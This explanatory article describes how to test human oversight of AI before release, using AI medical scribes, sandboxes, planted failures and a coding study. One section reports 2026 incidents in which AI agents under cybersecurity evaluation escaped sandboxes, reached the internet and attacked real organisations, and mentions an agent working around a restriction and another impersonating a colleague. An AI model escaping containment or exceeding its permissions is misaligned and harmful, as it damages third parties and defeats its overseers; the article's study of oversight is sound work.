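# Sandboxes, simulation and synthetic data for testing human oversight of AI before deployment

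## What it means to test human oversight before an AI system is released

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by a person who can detect its failures and override, stop or correct it. Hospitals, employers and public authorities use it as a safeguard against errors that engineers have not removed, and European Union law requires it for high-risk uses of AI. An oversight test examines this safeguard before the system goes into service. Testers place the people who will monitor the system (the overseers) in a controlled environment with it, present them with cases where the system fails and the testers know the correct answer, and record which failures the overseers catch and which they correct. Researchers in aviation and nuclear power have studied for decades how well people supervise automatic equipment, and many of their questions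 also apply to AI.

An AI medical scribe, for example, is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then reads and signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The draft note still included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. If a clinician signs that note, the next doctor to read it will think a colleague saw the rash.

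Fox and colleagues cannot tell whether the clinician would have struck it out, because they tested the scribes with no clinician at the signing stage. They acknowledge that their study does not measure what a signing clinician catches. A hospital needs to know this before it decides whether to buy a scribe. It can assume that clinicians read what they sign, or it can give some clinicians notes like this one to sign and count the errors they catch.

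### The steps of oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as something an organisation must deliberately assign to particular people and train them to do. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and monitor again because the intervention has changed what they are watching. For a test, it is convenient to divide the loop into five steps: notice, judge, decide, act, and confirm the repair.

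With the telephone note, the clinician has to notice that the draft contains an examination. They then have to judge that it is false and that it matters, which is harder at the end of a long surgery than straight after the call. Next they have to decide whether to delete the section, discard the draft and write the note by hand, or stop using the scribe for telephone calls. To act on the decision, they need an edit function, permission to use it and a spare minute. To confirm the repair, they have to check the saved record, because the invented sentence may already have gone into a referral letter.

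UTHealth Houston's *Trust but Verify*, teaching material on AI documentation, uses an example that is harder to notice than a described rash. The note reports a regular heartbeat and no leg swelling after a visit where nobody examined the heart. This is a silent failure, an error that triggers no alarm or failed check. The overseer has to look for it, and a normal finding gives them little reason to do so.

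Oversight can also fail after the overseer has noticed an error. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment services used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the formal authority to override it, but their workloads were excessive, they had no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An adviser could recognise that a category was wrong and still leave it in place. A test that only asked advisers to point out wrong categories would have missed this problem.

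Gaube and colleagues list the conditions that monitoring and intervention each depend on. For monitoring, the relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible in the circumstances. When a test goes badly, these conditions help identify the cause. If clinicians miss the invented examination because the screen hides the transcript, more training will not help much.

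### Approval, live monitoring and later review

No note from the AI scribe enters the record until the clinician approves it, so the clinician at least controls when to decide, however much pressure the queue of waiting patients creates. This arrangement is fairly simple to test because each note is either sound or faulty, and the clinician either approves it or does not.

Other systems act unless somebody stops them, so the overseer has to watch continuously and intervene before the effect occurs. The EDPS describes how an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. They also faulted Uber for a system design that did not adequately ensure that she was overseeing the car. A test of live monitoring therefore has to include time pressure and boredom, because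 an overseer who recognises every hazard in a set of photographs may still brake too late after an uneventful hour.

Later review takes place after decisions have taken effect. An organisation with too many cases to check one by one may have people examine a sample. The EDPS points out that harm may have occurred before the reviewer sees the file, and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. Later review can still find patterns better than the approval of single outputs can. A dozen invented examinations, all on telephone calls, point to a defect that the supplier should repair, whereas one alone looks like a slip. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, which they distinguish from the real-time correction of a single output and from compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces legal or contractual duties. The same person may do more than one of these jobs, as when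 a radiologist corrects a report and also tells the developers that the same error keeps coming back.

A good result in one of these arrangements is weak evidence about the others. For example, a test showing that a clinician edits notes well does not show whether the hospital would spot a pattern across ten thousand of them.

### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, but the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition consolidated to 27 July, marks no changes to the article.

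Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider may build them into the product, or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must then be in a position to do the following:

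- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
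- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the article also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

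For testing, automation bias should be defined slightly more widely, as the tendency to accept what a machine produces or leaves out without enough checking. This covers the clinician who signs the invented examination, and also one who assumes that a patient has no allergies because the scribe listed none. The second mistake is harder to see because there is no sentence to question. The EDPS reports that experiments have found the bias in experienced radiologists as well as beginners.

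The article requires that overseers be "enabled" to do their job, but it doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. A provider could therefore claim compliance by pointing to a manual, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such a checklist with a study in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers observe whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. The word "effectively" in the article's opening paragraph fits the study better, because someone who knows that people over-trust machines can still over-trust the system they oversee.

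### Why an error rate and a signature are not enough

Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, used the more familiar kind of test. It gave every company that wanted to sell AI scribes to health-care providers the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 approved systems made errors. Nine invented content, including "no masses found" when the recording contained nothing about masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, with no minimum mark. Doctors received guidelines telling them to review the notes manually, but the scribes did not have to make them attest that they had done so.

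Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objected that the audit described products of the 2024 generation, that the industry had known for years that they invented content, and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review" (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). His point about age is fair for the error counts, though Fox and colleagues still found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes they collected in June and August 2026. On review, Falk seems to concede more than he intends, because everyone does assume clinician review and Supply Ontario's test did not include it.

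The AI's error rate and the share of its errors that people catch are separate quantities. Suppose an AI scribe produces 31 faulty notes in every 100. If clinicians catch nearly all of them, the medical record stays almost clean. If they catch a third, about 21 faulty notes in every 100 enter the record with a doctor's signature. Testing the scribe alone gives the same result in both cases. Oversight would still need testing with a better scribe because, as the EDPS notes, people become less vigilant when failures are rare, so they may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

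Even the error rate depends on what reviewers are told to count as an error. Fox and colleagues used AI models to propose possible errors and other AI reviewers to verify them. They then gave one reviewing model the same 1,295 candidate errors twice. The model verified 9.3% of them when told to refute whatever it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. An oversight test that relied on errors found this way would be open to dispute about what counts as an error. Testers avoid most of that dispute by using planted failures, which are AI errors that they insert on purpose and for which they know the correct answer.

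The auditor proposed that the software require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. That would establish who is responsible and might slow some doctors down, but it would not show that they had found anything. In Spain, an external audit of VioGén, an algorithm police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure could come from officers who checked every case and usually agreed, or from officers who checked nothing, and the EDPS treats it with the same caution. Distinguishing the two groups requires cases in which somebody already knows that the recommendation is wrong.

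A test also needs cases in which the AI is right, because an overseer who rejects every note would catch every planted failure and still be useless in a clinic. Fox and colleagues met a similar problem when they asked two clinicians to judge a sample of claimed errors. One accepted 29 of 30 and the other accepted 16 of 16, including all 13 that the AI reviewers had rejected. Nearly all the claims may have been sound, or clinicians who are asked to check a flag may tend to agree with it. The researchers concede that their design cannot separate these explanations.

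### Sandboxes, simulations and synthetic data

"Sandbox" has two meanings in this field. A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an AI system can act without affecting real people, data or services. For a scribe, it could be a copy of the hospital's record software with no connection to the real records. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which an authority supervises a product's testing for a limited time under an agreed plan. Engineers can build a technical sandbox without telling any regulator, and a product in a regulatory sandbox may be used with real patients if the plan allows it. Neither kind of sandbox necessarily tests the human overseers. For example, Fox and colleagues describe an exercise in the British medicines regulator's sandbox that tested an automated judge. The judge, an AI model, graded artificial radiology summaries and grouped together two kinds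 of error that radiologists distinguish.

Simulation and synthetic data are also easy to confuse. A simulation imitates a situation, such as a telephone consultation with an actor as the patient or an overbooked morning clinic. Synthetic data are artificially generated records or cases that imitate real ones. A simulation can use old records of real patients, and a developer can feed synthetic records to an AI system without simulating a clinic.

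Fox and colleagues used both kinds of material. In 57 of the consultations, real clinicians talked to actors. The researchers wrote another 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that AI scribes tend to mishandle. These traps were meant for the scribe, unlike a planted failure, which is a finished AI error shown to a person. Verified failures appeared in 43.4% of notes from the acted consultations and 18.3% of notes from the scripts with traps. The two sets differ in more than their origin, so the gap does not prove that written cases are easier in general, but it is reason to be wary of a test that consists only of cases its designers wrote.

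### The parts of a test

The designers of an oversight test have to settle seven questions before it begins. For an AI scribe that drafts notes of telephone consultations, they might settle them as follows.

| Part | What the designers decide | Example: clinicians who sign a scribe's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | What to copy from the workplace, what to simulate and what to seal off | The usual record software on an isolated copy, with a full list of calls and the normal time for each |
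| Failures | Which errors to plant, how serious and how visible they are, and their prevalence (the share of cases in which the AI has failed) | An invented examination, a halved dose and a missing allergy, scattered among sound notes |
| Data | Whether the cases are real, acted or synthetic, and who confirms the correct answers | Recorded calls with actors, synthetic patient histories, and an answer key that two clinicians have checked |
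| People | Who takes part, with what expertise, training and workload | The doctors and nurses who will sign the notes in practice |
| Means of intervention | What overseers can do about a failure, and whether the controls work | Replay the call, edit or discard the draft, report the fault, switch the scribe off |
| Scoring | How to count what overseers catch, wrongly reject and repair | Detection rate (share of AI failures noticed), false alarm rate (share of correct outputs treated as failures), correction rate (share of noticed failures put right), and errors left in the saved record |
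| Release decision | Which results are good enough, who decides, and what follows a poor one | Limits that the hospital fixes in advance; if clinicians miss too many invented examinations, it keeps the scribe off telephone calls |

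## The test environment: what is copied, what is simulated and what is sealed off

To test clinicians who sign an AI scribe's notes, a hospital needs an environment where they can sign a bad note without it reaching a patient's record. The environment must also resemble their normal work closely enough that they read the notes as they usually would. These requirements conflict, because each connection to the real hospital makes the test more realistic but also adds another way for an error to leave the test environment.

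Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a test result describes a whole configured system, not the AI model alone. That system has four parts: the model, the software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions (the harness), the environment it acts in, and the person or institution that delegates the work. Redesigning a model's commands and the feedback it gets can change how well it does the same task. The same is probably true of the people who check the model. If clinicians catch 70% of the errors on a screen that shows the transcript beside the note, we don't know what share they would catch on a screen that hides the transcript.

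### Building a technical sandbox

Designers first watch clinicians at work and note which list they open the draft from, what else is on the screen, how many clicks away the transcript is, and what happens after the signature. The designers then install the same version of the record software with the same settings, including awkward ones such as a button that signs ten notes at once. With a faithful copy, testers can change one feature at a time and see whether clinicians miss errors because of the screen or for some other reason. They can also check whether a control works in practice. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the presence of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

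Even a good copy leaves out parts of the real setting. No receptionist interrupts the clinician, and the clinician has never met the patients, so they cannot draw on years of knowing someone to notice that a note sounds wrong. The copy can also go out of date. If the supplier updates the scribe a month later, the test results apply to a version that the hospital no longer uses, so the testers should at least record the version of every component.

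The record software exchanges messages with a pharmacy, a laboratory and a referral system, and the builders replace each of these with an imitation that accepts messages and returns plausible answers. This lets the testers trace an error into the other systems. If a clinician corrects a note after the referral letter has gone out, the testers can find the letter in the imitation referral system and count the repair as incomplete. However, an imitation only gives the answers its builders thought of. A real pharmacist might telephone to query a strange dose, giving the clinician a second chance to catch it. Unless somebody plays the pharmacist, the sandbox lacks that safeguard, and the test will overstate the harm that reaches the patient. If the imitation laboratory never loses a sample, the test will understate the harm.

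The safest starting point for the network is to refuse every outside connection and then open only those the work needs. Each run should also have its own credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems. These should be valid only inside the sandbox, so that a leaked key gives no access to real systems and the testers can tell which run used it. OpenAI used a partly open design to test its models. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, each run had an isolated environment and fetched software packages through an internal service instead of from the public internet, but many runs shared one credential for that service.

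Restrictions of this kind can make a task impossible. In a May 2026 training run, OpenAI gave an AI agent (a model that takes a series of actions with software tools) a spreadsheet to complete using files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get round the restriction. In a hospital test the effect would be less dramatic but still misleading. A scribe that normally looks up drug names in an online database would misspell more of them in a sealed sandbox, and the clinicians would spend the session catching errors that do not occur in real use. They would also lose access to the database themselves, which they might have used to check a dose.

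The test environment also has to record the AI and the overseer on the same clock. A useful log contains the draft, the moment the clinician opened it, whether they replayed the call, every edit, the signature and the final saved record. Testers can then distinguish a clinician who never scrolled down to the false finding from one who had it on screen for twenty seconds and left it in. Zhu and Cai call an AI system's work verifiable only when evidence outside the model's own account can confirm the result, and a clinician's memory of having checked everything needs the same outside confirmation. Testers can't tell from a log whether anyone read a passage that was on the screen, and people who know that every click is recorded probably read more carefully than usual.

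The builders save the state of the whole environment just before a failure appears, so that they can restore it for each participant. Forty clinicians can then meet the same wrong dose with the same patients waiting, and differences in what they catch come from the clinicians rather than from differences in the cases they saw. Testers can also replay a run from a saved state with and without an intervention to judge its effect. The saved state has to include the simulated services. Otherwise, the first clinician's prescription will still be in the simulated pharmacy when the second clinician starts.

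Such a sandbox is unrealistic in that nothing in it is final. Zhu and Cai observe that researchers often test an AI system's recovery from errors only in settings they can reset. A hospital cannot recall a letter that a patient has read, and an overseer who knows the simulation will be reset may take more risks, or intervene more freely, than they would at work.

### Comparing levels of realism

The AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), uses three environments that differ in how closely they resemble clinical practice. Seven medical AI products took part in its second phase, which ended in March 2026. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), all seven went through discussion workshops, and three also went through virtual and "real-world" testing, which took about five months.

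In the Airlock's workshops, which it calls a simulation environment, regulators, clinicians, patient representatives, developers and other experts talk through invented scenarios rather than operate a simulated clinic. Such a group can spot that a hospital has given nobody the job of reviewing a scribe's repeated errors, or that two professions each assume the other does it. The group can't determine how many errors a tired doctor would miss, and its members would probably disagree if asked to guess. Participants valued the open discussion, though some told the programme's evaluators that the sessions were too theoretical or that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them.

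In the virtual environment, developers run the product on controlled data. *Building on the Spirit of Exploration* (Robin, 2025) permits old patient records stripped of identifying details, synthetic data and simulated data. These are enough to measure the AI's errors if somebody has established the correct answers, but the paper's definition of the environment does not require an overseer to take part.

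The third environment moves the product into a clinical setting, under supervision. The name "real-world" overstates its realism a little, since MHRA says that the testing uses retrospective or synthetic data, stays separate from decisions about patients and is not a clinical investigation. The setting adds old computers, a slow network and interruptions. Testing with clinicians there could show whether an alert that looks obvious in a quiet office is still visible on a ward, although they would know that no patient's care depends on their response.

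Zhu and Cai similarly note that an AI agent may act in a visually rich simulator that its operators can reset, or may change something in a live hospital with a short text command. In oversight tests, too, how realistic the setting looks matters less than whether the overseer's decision has consequences.

The AI can also run alongside live work without its output being used. The scribe listens to today's telephone calls, with the patients' permission, and its drafts go into a locked folder while clinicians write their own notes. Reviewers later compare the two. This exposes the AI to current patients, accents and bad telephone lines that the designers of a test might not think to include. Reviewers can therefore estimate how often the AI fails in live work, and the designers of a sandbox test can use that estimate to decide how rare the failures in their test should be. However, clinicians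 also leave things out of their notes, so somebody has to settle disagreements by checking the recording.

Because nobody relies on the drafts, this arrangement does not show whether anyone would catch their errors. The hospital could ask a second clinician to review the drafts on the same day, which would show how long checking takes and which errors the reviewer finds. But this reviewer's only task is to inspect drafts, so the results may not apply to a clinician who wants to sign and call the next patient. The method works even less well for an AI agent that takes several steps. If the agent would have ordered a blood test, nobody orders it and no result arrives, so the agent's plan and the patient's treatment increasingly diverge.

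The claims that each arrangement can support are therefore quite different:

| Arrangement | What it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion workshop | Expert opinion on likely failures, missing controls and unclear responsibilities | Any detection rate, because nobody checks an output |
| Virtual test of the AI alone | The AI's error rate on cases with known answers | Whether people would catch the errors |
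| Sandbox test with overseers | Detection, false alarm and correction rates for those people, cases and conditions | Whether the rates hold on an ordinary working day |
| Clinical setting, old or synthetic cases, overseers taking part | The effect of the workplace and its equipment on those rates | How people act when a real patient depends on them |
| AI alongside live work, output not used | Prevalence and types of failure in current cases; with a reviewer, the time that checking takes | Whether clinicians who relied on the AI would notice its failures |

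More realistic arrangements are not better for every purpose. A hospital that wants to know whether clinicians notice a halved dose will learn more from a sandbox with overseers than from six months of drafts in a locked folder, because in the sandbox it knows which doses are wrong. The MHRA concludes that controlled testing cannot sufficiently reproduce performance in real use, and it wants developers to plan from the start for monitoring after release. Five months may also be too short, as the programme's technical experts suggested six to twelve.

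### Three test environments that failed to contain AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents under test had acted against real people or computer systems. All the cases occurred in cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The evaluators had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

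OpenAI intended its agents to have no internet access and, in most runs, no contact with one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents misused the internal package service to reach the internet and communicate with one another. An internal team saw signs of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service. Staff then took it offline, revoked credentials, made repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

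By the next day agents had reached the internet again by another route. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, was about activity inside its own network. Its staff did not connect the alert to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, 12 days after the agents regained internet access and about eight weeks after the internal team's first sighting.

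OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident. It now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. It has also tightened isolation and is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In June the run continued, but responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

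Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs, and the company concedes that some of them should have led to an earlier response. Outsiders know less about those early weeks than about the breach. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decision of 27 June falls outside that period.

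OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic's evaluations were meant to take place in closed environments provided by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left that access open. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

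Anthropic began its review of 141,006 runs on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next. The earliest, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that nothing in its response suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism became stronger when the first search proved incomplete. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January, which it discovered after finding in August that the search had missed some transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Evidence of the January incident had been in the company's logs for about seven months.

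These runs also show that realistic detail can create risks. In one exercise the fictional target company had the same name as a real website, and a model that could not reach the simulated target attacked the real company. Models took real systems for part of the exercise, whereas researchers usually worry about the reverse, evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. This confusion does not explain every case. In four runs an older model recognised that its target was real and continued, while a newer one stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few uncontrolled cases.

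Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones briefly, then resumed external testing with new safeguards. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring and hardened sandboxes among the changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built the evaluations in which all four incidents occurred, and that partners must now meet requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

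The third organisation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes this deliberate choice from Anthropic's own misconfiguration. AISI sealed off only its other internal systems, and the agents did not get into them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agents, which were supposed to confine themselves to a simulated network, took 19 actions against real people and organisations across 10 of 122 runs. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a maintainer of the project rejected the code.

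The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team began investigating within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. Until then, the activity had gone unnoticed for three days, without any monitoring of the evaluation as it ran. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. It also says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its evaluators must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action in real time, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

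### The people running a test are overseers too

Staff at all three organisations oversaw the AI systems they tested, and they failed at recognisable steps of the oversight loop. At Anthropic, nobody noticed the failure until another company's trouble gave them a reason to look. At OpenAI, people noticed but misjudged what they saw, and after the July repair they restarted the evaluations without establishing that the agents had no other way out. AISI's staff acted fast once they had an alert.

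A version of automation bias probably played a part. People who believe a sandbox is closed have little reason to read its logs, just as a clinician who trusts the scribe has little reason to replay the call. The number of runs makes this worse, because no team can read 141,006 transcripts as they appear. Automated monitoring can flag the transcripts that deserve attention, but someone must still judge the alert and have the authority to act on it, even at a weekend.

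A test plan should therefore name the person who can stop the session and specify what that person does when the evidence is unclear. It should also include a test of the sandbox and its monitoring. Before the session begins, an engineer can attempt a harmless connection to check that the sandbox blocks it and that an alert reaches the person in charge. Anthropic says the measures that could have prevented its incidents include checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time. OpenAI is automating simulated attacks on its own boundaries.

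Unlike an agent instructed to break into computers, an AI medical scribe is unlikely to escape the test environment. Misconfiguration is the more likely danger, and it does not require a capable AI. If the copied record software keeps the hospital's real mail settings, a referral letter containing a deliberately wrong dose will go to a real specialist, perhaps under a real patient's name. The testers can check for this by sending a dummy letter before the first clinician starts the test.

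## Planted failures and scripted scenarios

An AI scribe will make some errors of its own in the sandbox, but nobody knows in advance where they are, and each clinician may see different ones. Planting errors lets testers choose where those errors appear and which clinicians see them.

### How to plant a failure

The designers begin with a hazard, a way the AI's output could harm someone. This keeps them from filling the test with misspelt names, which are easy to plant and count but rarely hurt anyone. Many of the AI scribes Ontario's auditor examined recorded the wrong drug, so a medication error is a reasonable choice. The hazard could be that a patient takes half the dose they need.

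The designers then write the wrong output. They take an accurate draft note from a call in which the doctor prescribed 10 milligrams and change the dose to 5. They leave the rest of the scribe's wording alone, because a clinician might otherwise notice the designers' phrasing rather than the wrong dose. They also have to decide whether to change other mentions of the dose. If the medication list has 5 and the treatment plan has 10, a careful reader can find the error from the note alone. If both have 5, the clinician has to remember the call or replay it, which is a harder test.

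The designers write the answer key before anyone takes part. If the planted error is a wrong dose in a draft clinical note, the key gives the right dose and the point in the recording where the doctor states it. It also lists which repairs count. Correcting the figure counts, as does discarding the draft and writing the note by hand, but deleting the medication line does not. A good answer key also lists the evidence that would expose the error, so that testers can distinguish a clinician who never looked for that evidence from one who found it and misread it.

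Each faulty case needs a matching correct one, ideally the same call with the right dose in the draft. Half the clinicians get the faulty version to sign, and half get the correct one. If many clinicians also change the correct dose, the recording may be unclear or they may distrust every dose they see. A high detection rate on the faulty version is then weaker evidence that clinicians noticed the error. No clinician should get both versions, because comparing them would reveal the error.

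Clinicians should not know how many errors there are or where they are. They would soon notice a pattern if every fourth note contained an error, so the testers place the errors at random among sound notes. They also vary the order between participants, because people tire and learn during the test. If everyone saw the halved dose first and the invented examination last, and few caught the invented examination, it could be because it was hard to spot or because they were tired. Three kinds of case can appear in six orders, and using each order equally often, which psychologists call counterbalancing, lets testers separate the two explanations.

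### Choosing the kind of failure

A visible failure, unlike a silent one, sets off an alarm or fails an automatic check, so whether a failure is visible depends on the checks as much as on the error. If the record software compares each dose with the normal range, a tenfold overdose is visible, but a halved dose may be silent. Testers use visible failures to find out whether people respond to a warning and know what to do, but only silent failures show whether people look for errors without a warning.

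Omissions need different preparation from false statements, because the note contains no wrong sentence to correct. If the scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, the matching correct case pairs the same note with a call in which the patient mentions no allergy. Designers also have to agree that the missing item mattered, because every note leaves out most of the conversation.

An AI agent on a long task can also make one early mistake and build on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The mistake typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The percentages are rough, because an AI model did the tracing and rated its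 confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs. However, the paper cites an earlier analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error also came early and the symptoms much later.

In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some software. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. An overseer who checked halfway through would have seen an agent waiting for an answer, which is normal.

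Testers can plant this kind of failure by putting a false belief into the agent's memory about a fifth of the way through the task. If they script everything that follows, each overseer sees the same material, but the script has no answers to unexpected questions. If they instead let the agent continue live from the faulty state, it will answer questions, but two overseers may soon be watching quite different failures. Either way, the testers should record whether and when the overseer noticed the failure. They should also check that the repair removed the false belief from memory, because otherwise the agent will act on it again.

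### An experiment with silent defects in program code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) used most of these methods in a laboratory study of 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills. Each participant asked a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs, to complete six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks in two, and had a visible defect in the other two. The visible defects failed the checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass the checks before handing in a task, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

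The six silent defects were all small mistakes of logic, and the researchers specified in advance what would reveal each of them:

| Task | Silent defect | What exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | One class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | A member who checked into two classes | 3 of 12 |
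| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the list, not the latest | Repeated readings listed out of time order | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" again when sorting | Tags that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 |
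| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across the six defects, which is at least as important for anyone designing a test. All six met the same definition of silent, and the pilot had not revealed how much they differed in difficulty. A hospital that planted only one medication error could therefore get a very good or very bad result because of which error it chose.

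In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 of those, the extra check was generic, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to check its work. In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases and recognised the defect in the other 30, of which they repaired 26. Participants resolved two more defects without a targeted test. Those who recognised a defect usually repaired it, and most failures came earlier, when participants had not looked in the right place. If the researchers had counted only whether participants made an extra check, oversight would have appeared to work in 92% of cases.

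Participants' confidence was no better as a guide. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in studies of an agent that operates a computer. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Time was more informative in the coding study, where participants spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the defects after finding them.

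The resolution rate rose from 27.8% in the first round of three tasks to 51.4% in the second. Participants saw their first-round results between rounds, and one who had failed a task they thought had gone well said they began to suspect a trap. Participants made extra checks about as often in both rounds, but in the second they chose the right checks more often, and the checks more often led them to recognize the defect. They may have learned to check code better, or learned that this test contained hidden defects, and the study's design cannot distinguish between the two. A hospital that wants to know how its clinicians perform on an ordinary day should therefore withhold results until it has finished measuring.

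Dissanayake and colleagues also examined how well participants handled silent defects after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came directly after the failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came between. This suggests that people pay closer attention after a warning and less after one success, but the second figure comes from only six people, and one more success would have doubled it to 18.2%. The paper's totals also imply 14 successes after a visible failure, one more than these two groups contain. Across all silent defects, participants did about equally well before a visible failure (38.9%) and after one (40%). The two groups also had different mixes of tasks, although the difference in success rates remained after an adjustment for difficulty. The researchers call the finding suggestive, but it is still a reason for test designers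 not to place every silent failure straight after a visible one.

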